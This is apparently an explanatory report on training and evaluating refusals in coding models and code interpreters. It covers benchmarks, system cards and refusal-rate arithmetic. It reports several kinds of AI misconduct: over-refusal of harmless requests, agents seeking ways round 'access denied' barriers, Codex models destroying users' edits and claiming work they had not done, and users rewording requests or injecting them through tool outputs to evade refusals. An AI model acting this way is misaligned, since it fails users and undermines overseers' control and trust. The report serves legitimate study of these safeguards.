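1. The provider writes a policy. OpenAI already had rules against harmful tasks, which led the model to refuse, for example, to build a website for selling illegal drugs. For codex-1 it added a more detailed policy on malware.
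2. The provider collects requests that violate the policy, harmless requests, and borderline ones. Real conversations contain few examples of some dangerous situations, so OpenAI generated prompts, pieces of code and container configurations that involve malware.
3. People or another model write a target answer for each request. Ransomware gets a refusal, a question about how to detect ransomware gets an explanation, and an encrypted backup gets working code.
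4. The provider trains the model to reproduce these answers.
5. The model writes answers of its own, a grader scores them against the policy, and further training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning.
6. The provider tests the model on new requests and counts both the harmful ones it carries out and the harmless ones it refuses.
7. The failures become new training examples, and the cycle begins again.

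Training on target answers minimises a quantity called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer:

*L*(θ) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ) = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; θ)

Here *x* is the request and the rest of the context, and *y* is the target answer. θ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The sum Σₜ runs over all positions in the answer.

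If a refusal has three tokens and the model at first gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole refusal has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. If training raises the three values to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the probability of the refusal rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.18. This formula does not include the policy. The model is trained only on requests and answers, so it learns whatever pattern best predicts the answers, which may not match the policy.

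In reinforcement learning there is no fixed target answer. A simple reward that sets helpfulness against policy violations is:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *H*(*x*, *y*) − λ*V*(*x*, *y*)

*R* is the reward for answering the request *x* with the answer *y*. *H* measures how helpful the answer is and *V* how badly it violates the policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight λ sets how much a violation lowers the reward.

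Suppose a user asks for ransomware. A working program has *H* = 0.9 and *V* = 1, while a refusal has *H* = 0.2 and *V* = 0. If λ is 0.5, the program's reward is 0.4 and the refusal's is 0.2, so training would teach the model to write ransomware. If λ is 2, the program's reward drops to −1.1, so training would teach the model to refuse.

But a larger weight isn't always better. Suppose another user asks for an encrypted backup, and a cautious grader gives the working program *V* = 0.2 because it resembles ransomware. The program earns 0.5 with λ at 2, which is more than the 0.2 for a refusal, but only −0.1 with λ at 5, so the model learns to refuse backups.

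*HIPO* (2026) adjusts such a weight automatically. It treats obedience to system-prompt rules as a constraint and makes the answer as useful to the user as possible within that constraint. A dual variable serves as λ. In methods of this kind, the weight rises while the model breaks the rules too often and falls once it complies well enough. The result still depends on how accurately the graders measure compliance and usefulness.

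Refusals trained in this way are not permanent, since later fine-tuning by customers can weaken them.

### How examples fix the boundary

Training a model to refuse code that would use up the container's memory is a poor substitute for setting a memory limit on the container. But such a refusal rule clearly illustrates how training examples shape a refusal, because anyone can calculate which requests violate it.

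Suppose a provider trains a model for a container with 1 GB of memory. All of its violating examples involve files of several gigabytes, and all of its harmless examples involve files of a few megabytes. The intended rule, "decline if the code needs more than 1 GB", predicts every target answer correctly. So does the much cruder rule "decline if the request mentions gigabytes". The examples give the model no reason to prefer the intended rule, and the crude one is easier to learn from text. The two rules differ on requests unlike the examples:

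| Request | Memory needed | Intended rule | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a 10 GB table in one piece | At least 10 GB | Decline | Decline |
| Count the lines of a 10 GB file, reading one line at a time | A few megabytes | Run | Decline |
| Store the distance between every pair of 50,000 points, from a file of 1 MB | 20 GB | Decline | Run |

The last figure comes from the size of the full table, which holds 50,000 × 50,000 distances at eight bytes each.

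To bring the learned boundary closer to the intended one, the provider needs pairs of requests that look alike but require different answers. One pair could read the same 10 GB file, first all at once and then line by line. Another could ask for the distances between 5,000 points, which take only 200 MB, and then between 50,000. File size alone doesn't predict the answer in these pairs, so the model has to learn something about how programs use memory.

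Whether the model should refuse also depends on the container's size. The table of distances is too large for a 1, 4 or 16 GB container but fits in a 64 GB one. If the training examples never state the container's size, the model will learn the limit that applied when the provider made the examples. A developer who then pays for a larger container may still get refusals.

Guo and colleagues' training set includes harmless requests that the attacker has rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing one counts as a failure. In one such task, the higher-priority message gives a password and states that it is not confidential. When the researchers removed these requests from the set, the model's average robustness score rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957. But its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.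 The model had mostly learned to refuse more, but tests that contained only attacks would have made it look better.

Legitimate code can resemble malware. OpenAI gives the example of low-level kernel work, which can use the same techniques. A model trained without examples of such work would learn to avoid a whole branch of programming.

### Teaching the text of the policy

Since ordinary fine-tuning leaves the model to infer the policy from the answers, OpenAI developed a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches the policy's text. The company used it for o1 and o3. These are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, their intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, summarise how the training works:

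1. Every safety-related request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of safe and unsafe outputs. The trainers attach the specification to the request and tell a reasoning model to consult it.
2. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, followed by an answer.
3. A judge model, which also has the specification, removes the examples with unsafe answers.
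4. The trainers take the specification out of the request. They then fine-tune the model on the bare request as input, with the chain of thought and the answer as the target.

In the loss, *x* no longer contains the policy, but *y* contains reasoning that relies on it. To predict that reasoning, the model has to recall the relevant parts of the policy. Reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour.

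When asked to encrypt a folder, such a model can recall that the policy depends on the owner's consent and look for signs of that consent in the conversation. This should work better than reacting to the word "encrypt", especially in situations that the examples did not cover. But the model still has only the user's account of who owns the files. It also learned the policy as it stood during training, so any later change requires new training or a correction in the system prompt.

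### Judging the answer instead of the request

Under deliberative alignment, o3 still had to decide whether to comply or refuse, and its decision could depend on how a request was worded. Yuan and colleagues gave it two questions about firing pyrotechnics that asked for exactly the same technical details, so answering either would have been equally dangerous. o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded more like a plan to cause harm.

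OpenAI's next method, safe completions, trains the model to judge its answer and not only the user's apparent intent. The company introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. The target answers now take one of three forms:

- The model answers a harmless request in full.
- If the policy restricts the content but does not forbid it, the model gives general guidance without operational detail.
- If the model cannot safely help with any part of the request, it declines, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

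The main change is in the reward for reinforcement learning:

*r* = *h* · *s*

Here *r* is the reward for one answer. The safety score *s* runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score *h* also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can raise *h* by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying needs in another way, such as by clearly explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative.

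With the earlier numbers, working ransomware now gets 0.9 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a refusal with helpful advice on protecting files might get 0.5. The backup program, with its small apparent risk, gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, more than either refusal. Multiplying the scores removes the need to choose λ, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. Training also favors safe ways to help, because a completely useless answer gets zero too.

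OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The old policy depended on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of a criminal method can therefore be acceptable even when step-by-step instructions are not. Intent still matters when it is clear, so if a user states a plan to cause harm, the model should decline even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

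Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. A reasoning model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. OpenAI saw a similar pattern when it compared GPT-5 with o3, though those models differ in many other ways. The controlled comparison is good evidence for the method, but OpenAI supplied the policy, the prompts and the grader. The researchers also note that their classification of intent tended to label dual-use prompts as malicious.

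This method works less well for code than for advice, because general guidance on a dangerous subject can inform a reader without being enough to act on, while a program usually either works or doesn't. Judging the answer is no better than judging the request for telling whether the encryption program is meant for backup or extortion. However, a model can leave out parts that no backup needs, such as code that spreads to other machines.

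Yuan and colleagues' graders score only the final response. In a code interpreter, the model may run many commands before it writes that response, and a refusal at the end does not restore a file that an earlier command deleted. OpenAI's tests of Astra as an agent therefore also score its actions.

### What providers have published about code

According to its documents, OpenAI trains its models specifically to refuse requests for malicious code. In September 2025, it described the same malware training for GPT-5-Codex as it had for codex-1. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) also lists special safety training for harmful tasks, alongside the sandbox.

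OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives more detail on where the intended boundary lies. The company divides security-related requests by risk:

- For low-risk dual-use requests, such as educational exercises, the model should comply fully.
- For high-risk dual-use requests, such as complex techniques for exploiting security flaws, it should help as far as it can without giving the high-risk details.
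- For harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords or data, it should refuse or steer towards something safer.

By September 2026, OpenAI had also trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This makes a trained refusal somewhat more like an adjustable setting, although it depends on OpenAI flagging the right users.

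Bhatt and colleagues at Meta wrote 500 prompts that ask a model to misuse a code interpreter, for example to escape from the container, gain administrator rights or attack other systems. They recommend training models to refuse such requests as a second layer of defense behind a hardened sandbox. Wan and colleagues, also at Meta, recommend adding a classifier, the company's Llama Guard 3. Readers cannot tell from these recommendations which examples Meta used to train Llama.

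Besides its work on malicious code, OpenAI describes training models how to behave in a container during ordinary tasks. Its Codex models sometimes destroyed data when they encountered changes a user had made during a task. While training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. While training codex-1, OpenAI made some tasks impossible by removing files or altering containers. It penalised the model for claims that did not match its actions and rewarded it for admitting what was missing. On OpenAI's test of such situations, the share of honest reports rose from 15% to 85%.

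Training a model to refuse kinds of code is different from fine-tuning it to obey an interpreter's ordinary rules, such as which folders it may write to. OpenAI uses the sandbox to enforce those rules. The codex-1 document lists file and network access under sandboxing. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says the sandbox restricts edits to the current workspace and switches off network access by default. On a user's own Mac or Linux computer, the operating system's security features enforce these limits.

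There is therefore no proof that providers fine-tune models on lists of permitted folders, though OpenAI could have done so without publishing it. A model can also learn to keep to permitted folders as a by-product of other training. OpenAI trained codex-1 on real programming tasks in many environments, where attempts to write to a forbidden folder would also have failed. But neither possibility would explain why a provider should rely on the model to enforce a rule that the sandbox already enforces.

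Training affects what a model does after it runs into a limit. OpenAI tested this by placing models in simulated workplaces just after they had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so the improvement doesn't come from practice on the test. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off its other safeguards. Still, when Astra tried to get around the barrier, the outcome depended on whether the barrier held.

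For some actions, such as purchases and certain messages, OpenAI trains Astra to follow a written confirmation policy, which the deployed agent receives as instructions on when to stop and ask the user. In tests with ambiguous tasks, adding the policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. As with the reminders that Guo and colleagues tested, the policy helped the weaker model far more than the stronger one. A container limit could not replace the policy, because a container cannot detect whether the user approved a purchase.

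## How often models refuse harmful requests, and harmless ones

A model that refused every request to run code would never help an attacker, but nobody could use it to draw a chart either. Evaluators therefore measure refusals with two rates:

compliance rate = harmful requests that the model carries out or helps with ÷ all harmful requests in the test

false refusal rate = harmless requests that the model refuses as if they were harmful ÷ all harmless requests in the test

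If a model being tested writes 30 of 200 requested attack programs and refuses 8 of 400 harmless requests, its compliance rate is 15% and its false refusal rate is 2%.

Many responses partly help and partly refuse, but both formulas require each one to be classified as help or refusal. A model trained on safe completions might describe how ransomware works and leave out the code, and the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as help. The same model can also answer a request once and refuse it the next time, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

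### Meta's interpreter test of 2024

CyberSecEval 2 includes 500 prompts for misusing a code interpreter, with 100 in each of five categories: container escapes, gaining administrator rights, attacks on other systems, keeping a malicious program running after a reboot, and social engineering, which means deceiving people, for example with fraudulent emails. Bhatt and colleagues sent the prompts one at a time to models from Meta's Llama and Code Llama families and to OpenAI's GPT models. A separate judge model then labelled each response as compliance or refusal.

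Nobody ran the code that the models wrote, which made the test safe, inexpensive and easy to repeat. The compliance rate therefore measures only whether a model will write the requested code. A program with a fatal bug counts as compliance, and so does an attempted escape that the sandbox would have stopped.

Each model received 500 requests for malicious programs and complied with between 13% and 47% of them, with an average of 35% across models. (The paper's conclusion gives the same range for prompt injection, probably by mistake.) The requests were easy to recognize as harmful because they asked for attacks openly.

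Because of this result, Bhatt and colleagues recommended trained refusals as a second layer behind the sandbox, but they wrote that no training can guarantee that a model will never output malicious code. Their best argument for the training is that social engineering and attacks on other systems can succeed without escaping the sandbox, because they can use the container's ordinary functions, such as sending a message.

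These results describe models from 2023 and early 2024. They also don't reliably show which models were better trained, because a closed system such as GPT-4 may have had extra safeguards outside the model that the researchers could not see.

Another test in the same suite, which uses requests for help with cyberattacks in general and no interpreter, suggests that refusals were already becoming more common. Average compliance fell from 52% in the first edition, published in December 2023, to 28% in March and April 2024. Some of that drop may be due to the different selection of models, since the second round included Llama 3 and Google's Gemini Pro. The models complied least with requests to hide an intruder or run an intruder's code, and most with requests to find machines on a network, which administrators also need to do. The gap between these groups of requests shrank from 34 percentage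 points to 10.

### What refusals cost the user

Bhatt and colleagues also wrote harmless cybersecurity prompts that could look malicious to a model. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%.

CodeLlama-70B refused far more of the harmful prompts than the other Code Llama models did, and nearly as many as the best models in the test. Its responses to the harmless prompts suggest that it did so partly by refusing security questions in general. Most of the other models refused attacks and still answered borderline questions, so the researchers described the trade-off as small. However, their harmless prompts came from the general cyberattack test, and models may refuse borderline requests to run code at a different rate than borderline security questions.

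Their definition also covers only harmless requests that a model mistakes for harmful ones. It leaves out refusals in which a model wrongly denies its own abilities, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and these are common with interpreters. In *Help OpenAI fix over-refusals!*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, an employee named Shawn asked users for examples of needless refusals, preferably from the Code Interpreter model. The model sometimes refused to handle PDF files, although it could write code to read them. It also declined to run programs because it assumed, without trying them, that a software package was missing. Some of these refusals appeared only once in ten attempts.

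The complaints are old, since the replies mention a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as new, but they show what such refusals are like for a user. One person spent about 15 minutes working out that the words "break functionality" in an innocent request had caused a series of strange refusals. Another found that ChatGPT flagged the Japanese word for "journaling" as a possible policy violation, but only when it was written with a short hyphen instead of the usual long-vowel mark. A third user investigated by running two words through OpenAI's moderation tool, a separate classifier, which scored one at 0.53 for sexual content and the other at 0.002.

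### Scores for newer models

By late 2025, the simplest tests of harmful requests had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from that time, responded safely to 99.78% of requests that violated the company's policy, according to the commentary *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*. It refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cybersecurity was one of the main topics of these Opus 4.5 refusals. The commentator considered the rate acceptable because the refusals were limited to sensitive subjects.

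These figures cover many subjects besides code. The news report *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle* describes a test of malicious coding with an agent in which Opus 4.5 refused all 150 requests. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would still refuse all 150 in about 22% of such tests, because 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. A model that complied with 2% would do so in about 5% of tests.

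The same model did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a test that included requests to create malware and to write code for flooding a website with traffic. Refusals learned in short conversations may not carry over fully to an agent's longer tasks.

Anthropic reran a Claude Code test of malicious, dual-use and harmless tasks on Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its *System Card* (April 2026). According to *Claude Code*, a summary of the card, the model refused 96.72% of the malicious tasks and succeeded on 92.75% of the dual-use and harmless ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused only 80.94% of the malicious tasks but succeeded on 97.47% of the rest.

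Mythos Preview complied with about a sixth as many malicious requests as Sonnet 4.6, but failed on almost three times as many legitimate or ambiguous ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only Sonnet 4.6 had an extra reminder attached to its file tool. The legitimate or ambiguous group also includes dual-use tasks, some of which a cautious developer might want the model to decline, so a success rate of 92.75% does not mean a false refusal rate of 7.25%.

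In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests needlessly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that Opus 5.5 helped with dual-use and harmless security tasks most often of the models compared, but refused malicious requests least often. The trade-off that Bhatt and colleagues called small in 2024 is thus still visible in much more capable models. A higher refusal rate may only mean that a developer has chosen a more cautious setting, so readers need the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests to judge whether a model has become better at telling them apart.

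Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards in its products. That is the right way to measure trained refusals, but it doesn't measure how many malicious requests succeed in the finished product. Results may also differ between Anthropic's own app and applications built by other developers. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt.

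Safeguards outside the model also block requests. Anthropic designed those of Claude Fable 5.1 to block some dual-use exchanges, and in the Opus 5.5 card it described a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. Either the model or a classifier can block a security researcher's harmless request, so a developer estimating how often this happens would have to count the model's false refusals and the classifiers' false alarms together.

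The blogger thezvi explains in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI builds its test of forbidden content around the hardest cases, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking. Using hard cases helps compare two versions of a model, because neither gets a near-perfect score, but the failure rate will be higher than for ordinary harmful requests. The test also covers forbidden content in general, so it can't replace a test of malicious code that a model writes and runs.

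Lower scores do not always mean worse behaviour. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later Anthropic model, thezvi noted that the general harmlessness scores had declined somewhat, though most remained very high. He suspected that the model was often right and the scoring rules were wrong.

### Why most refusals can be mistakes

When harmful requests are rare, most of a model's refusals can be mistaken even if it refuses nearly all harmful requests and few harmless ones. Suppose an interpreter receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. It then refuses 95 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones.

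- It correctly refuses 95 harmful requests and lets 5 through.
- It wrongly refuses 2% of 99,900 harmless requests, which is 1,998.
- Of its 2,093 refusals, 95 are correct, or about 4.5%.

The share is so low because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one. In general:

share of refusals that are correct = *q*(1 − *c*) / [*q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*f*]

Here *q* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the compliance rate and *f* is the false refusal rate. The table keeps *q* at 0.1% and varies *c* and *f*.

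| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Correct refusals | False refusals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 99% | 2% | 99 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 95 | 200 | 32% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 50 | 66% |

Cutting the false refusal rate to a tenth of its value raises the share sevenfold, while stopping four more harmful requests hardly changes it. At this scale, a difference like that between 0.23% and 0.05% matters a great deal, though it may look trivial in a system card.

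False refusal rates from tests such as CyberSecEval 2 cannot be used directly in this formula, because their harmless prompts were chosen to look suspicious, while most people who use an interpreter want a chart or a converted file. If 1% of harmless requests were borderline, and the model refused 15% of those and none of the others, it would make about 150 false refusals, and 39% of all its refusals would be correct. At CodeLlama-70B's rate of 70%, it would make about 700 false refusals, and 12% of all its refusals would be correct. These false refusals would also fall on a small group of people, such as network defenders.

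Training a model to refuse harmful requests may be worthwhile even if few of its refusals are correct. In the first example, the model refuses 21 harmless requests for every harmful one. That may be justified if the harmful request would have led to an attack on a hospital, but may not be if the attacker could easily get the same program elsewhere. In either case, a single refusal is very weak evidence that the user intended harm.

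### Why scores from different tests cannot be compared

Young and Moody (2026) explain in *REFUSAL EVALUATION IN CODING LLMs AND CODE AGENTS* why CyberSecEval 2's average of 35% cannot be compared with the 2026 scores to calculate how much models have improved. Their May 2026 review compares thirteen public collections of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. The collections contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts, and "refusal rate" means something different in almost every one.

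Tests of refusal use very different tasks. AdvBench consists of short, blunt requests. RMCBench also includes tasks that involve working on existing malicious code, and MalwareBench starts from detailed requirements for malicious programs. The prompts in Scam2Prompt look like ordinary programming requests, but they tend to produce code containing scam website addresses.

| Collection | Prompts | Result across the models tested |
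|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 requests on malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation | Nearly all refused |
| RMCBench (2024) | 473 requests to write or work on malicious code | 28.71% refused |
| MalwareBench (2025) | 320 handwritten requirements, in their original wording | 60.93% refused |
| Scam2Prompt (2025) | 1,559 harmless-looking programming requests | 12.7% to 43.8% produced malicious code, depending on the model |

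The first two rows come from different prompts and different models, so they don't show that models became worse between 2023 and 2024. RMCBench's average also combines very different rates, since the models refused 40.36% of requests made in ordinary language but only 11.52% of those that supplied code. For Scam2Prompt, a good model would write the program without the scam address rather than refuse, because the user has asked for something legitimate.

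The definition of compliance can change a result as much as the choice of prompts. JAWS-Bench, a test of programming agents, checks separately whether an agent accepts a request and whether the resulting code runs. On its text prompts, agents accepted 61% of requests on average, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish, and either number could be reported as the failure rate. Putting a model inside an agent also raised the success rate of attacks by about 1.6 times compared with plain prompts, which is consistent with the weaker results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

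Some collections of test prompts mix requests for explanations with requests for programs, which models may refuse at different rates. Young and Moody report that thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests to explain harmful techniques but refused matching requests to write the code less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. This is the reverse of OpenAI's policy for safe completions, under which a general explanation is more acceptable than a working program. The figures come from Young and Moody's own unpublished benchmark, so other researchers cannot yet check them. Coding models may also differ from the general models behind hosted interpreters.

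If models refuse requests for explanations and requests for code at different rates, a test's mix of the two can by itself change a model's score. For example, a model that refuses 95% of requests for explanations and 60% of requests for code would refuse 88% of requests in a test with 80% explanations, but 67% in a test with 80% code.

The collections also categorize malicious code differently. Some have no formal scheme, while another has 41 families of techniques. Young and Moody combine them into 22 categories and find few prompts about attacks on hardware, connected devices or the software supply chain. A model can therefore have a high average refusal rate even if it often complies with requests for those attacks. Hosted interpreters also get little attention. CIRCLE tests them with requests that would exhaust a machine's resources. Young and Moody exclude CIBER because it measures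 how well interpreter agents resist attacks such as prompt injection, rather than whether they refuse requests from malicious users.

Even for a single collection, the score depends on who labels the responses. None of the thirteen reports a standard measure of agreement between raters for its refusal labels. The measure that Young and Moody recommend, Fleiss' kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

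κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the observed agreement between raters, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if they assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Suppose two judges agree on 90% of responses, and 90% of all their labels are "refusal". Because refusals are so common, chance alone would give an agreement of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so κ is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

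Labelling errors distort the measured compliance rate most when few requests succeed. If a model's true compliance rate is 5% and the judge mislabels one response in ten, the measured rate will be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%, almost three times the true figure. Errors of this size are realistic. MalwareBench compared three judge models' labels with experts' labels for 300 responses, using a scheme that also graded code quality. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, and the other two models less than 70%. Merging the quality grades into two broad groups raised GPT-4o's agreement to about 90%.

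Young and Moody recommend using a panel of judge models from different companies and reporting kappa for every set of labels. They have released such a panel, so they have a stake in this advice. Their review also contains errors. For instance, they call CIRCLE the only collection that covers hosted interpreters, although their own table lists an interpreter test under CyberSecEval. Several judges can share the same mistake, so a high kappa would show only that the labels are consistent. Checking whether the labels are correct requires people who can read the code and recognise what it would do.

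## What happens when the same request is reworded

A refusal rate measures how a model responds to one wording of each request, usually on a single attempt, but users can ask again. Some repeat the request unchanged, since the same model may refuse it once and answer it the next time. Others rephrase it innocently, to be clearer or because they suspect that a particular word caused a mistaken refusal. One forum user, for example, traced a series of refusals to the phrase "break functionality". Still others know why the model refused and change the wording to hide their purpose.

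A model often can't distinguish a user who rewords a request innocently from one who is trying to evade a restriction, because both may send exactly the same text. Tests don't fully separate the two either, because researchers write or generate the reworded prompts themselves. The results show how a wording affects the model, but not how many users would use that wording or why.

Users' own accounts are weaker evidence. In the 2023 user report on ChatGPT's interpreter, several of the recited rules did not hold, which shows that such failures are possible. But people seldom post about unsuccessful attempts, so these accounts give little idea of how often rewording a request works.

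### Direct and indirect requests to hosted interpreters

CIRCLE, one of the thirteen collections that Young and Moody reviewed, tests interpreters that the providers host themselves. It dates from July 2025 and covers four models from OpenAI and three from Google. Its 1,260 prompts ask for code that uses a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty are direct prompts that openly name the resource, and the other 1,200 are indirect prompts that make the task sound innocent.

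The interpreters ran the models' code. GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models tested, then sorted each result into one of six groups: refusal, safer alternative, follow-up question, incorrect code, fulfilled request or timeout.

Refusals were rare, ranging from 0.5% of all prompts for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini. o4-mini also fulfilled the most requests, at 70.2%, which the CIRCLE paper describes as paradoxical. But o4-mini asked a follow-up question for only 0.6% of prompts, compared with 37.1% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Because the test stopped after the first reply, it can't show what GPT-4.1 Mini would have done once the user had answered.

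The paper's main claim about wording is that indirect prompts substantially weaken the models' defences. The refusal rates for each model give little support for this:

| Model | Direct prompts refused | Indirect prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0% | 1.7% |
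| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 7.4% |

On average, the seven models refused 1.9% of direct prompts and 3.0% of indirect ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview refused direct prompts more often than indirect ones, and it refused just eight direct prompts (13.3%).

Sixty direct prompts are too few to show whether an innocent framing makes refusals more likely. A model that refuses 5% of such prompts would still refuse none of the 60 in about one test out of 20, because 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

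The paper's summary comparison reports that models fulfilled 25.0% of direct prompts and 16.0% of indirect ones, and that 6.7% of direct prompts and 29.3% of indirect ones timed out. But all four figures match the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, and other models' results differ. For example, o4-mini fulfilled 60.0% of direct prompts and 70.7% of indirect ones.

The paper also cites a chi-square value of 3,803 as evidence that the type of prompt strongly influences the outcome. Chi-square measures how far a set of results departs from what one would expect if all groups behaved alike:

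χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

*O* is the number of results observed in each category for each group, and *E* is the number expected. The groups appear to be the 14 combinations of model and prompt type. Differences between the seven models, calculated from their overall results, account for about 3,500, or more than nine-tenths of the value. That share would be smaller if more than one prompt in 21 had been direct, but the value still can't measure the effect of wording.

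Wording did affect how often models produced incorrect code. GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 41.7% of direct prompts but only 4.6% of indirect ones, and o4-mini for 33.3% and 7.2%. CIRCLE's "incorrect" group includes programs that carry out a simplified version of the task. A model asked openly to fill the memory may, out of caution, write a program that uses less without saying so, instead of refusing. It may also have made a mistake, and the six groups don't distinguish between the two.

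Fulfilling a request was not necessarily harmful. The prompts stayed within the interpreters' normal limits, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory and no network connection. In one published response, the model worked out the largest table of numbers that would fit into about 2 GB, which a data analyst might reasonably ask it to do.

Timeouts are difficult to compare across providers because the test counted a timeout after three minutes, but the paper also mentions Google's limit of 30 seconds. A program that needs one minute could therefore time out on Google's service and count as fulfilled on OpenAI's. This may partly explain why 65.1% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview ended in a timeout, compared with 12.2% for o4-mini. Where the provider's time limit stopped the program, the result shows that a container limit worked.

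CIRCLE therefore suggests that models in 2025 rarely refused requests for resource-heavy code, however they were worded. It is weaker evidence that innocent framing got past the models' refusals, because training had given them little tendency to refuse such requests. Requests that models usually refuse would be a better test of rewording, but the available tests of that kind used other interpreters.

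### The same operation in words and in code

A user can ask an interpreter to run a finished program or can describe in ordinary language what the program should do. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu et al., 2024) compared these two kinds of request. It covered 25 risky situations, such as deleting a sensitive system file, with 30 Python programs for each. GPT-4 translated the programs for 20 of the situations into Bash, bringing the total to 1,350 programs. Each program was also summarized briefly and described in detail in ordinary language, so the three forms together gave 4,050 test cases.

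The researchers ran the cases on 19 agents, which combined various language models with three open-source frameworks for running code. Each agent worked in a container prepared with the necessary files, websites and running programs. After each attempt, a script checked the agent's reply, the code's output and the state of the container, which is a stricter test than only reading the model's answer. For a deletion, for instance, it checked whether the file was still there. The script then recorded the attempt as a refusal, a failed execution or a success.

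Agents refused risky operations less often when the request was in ordinary language than in code. They also refused Python programs more often than Bash programs. The Python and Bash versions of each program were supposed to have the same effect, so the programming language alone seems to have affected whether the agents refused.

Agents also refused more often when the risk concerned the operating system or files than when the code merely had a flaw that created a security weakness. Agents with stronger models such as GPT-4 tended to refuse more of the risky operations. In a separate part of the test, on requests for malicious software, the stronger models also wrote more effective programs.

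Ba, Li and Li (2026), in *CIBER*, repeated the comparison with newer models and more tests. They reused RedCode's 25 situations, so their results don't independently confirm RedCode's. They tested six models in two open-source interpreters, Open Interpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter, neither of which is a provider's hosted service. Three were small models fine-tuned for OpenCodeInterpreter. The other three, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, ran in Open Interpreter.

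The harmful request took one of three forms: a plain instruction, a detailed description of the code, or the code itself. It reached the model through the user's message, a tool's output, an invented conversation history or an altered system prompt. The table gives the results for user messages separately because only that route resembles a user rewording a request.

| Form of the request | Success, all four routes | Refusal, all four routes | Success, user's message | Refusal, user's message |
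|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of code | 62.5% | 8.4% | 75.5% | 10.7% |
| Plain instruction | 55.6% | 11.1% | 59.0% | 13.8% |
| Code | 48.4% | 14.0% | 54.1% | 21.9% |

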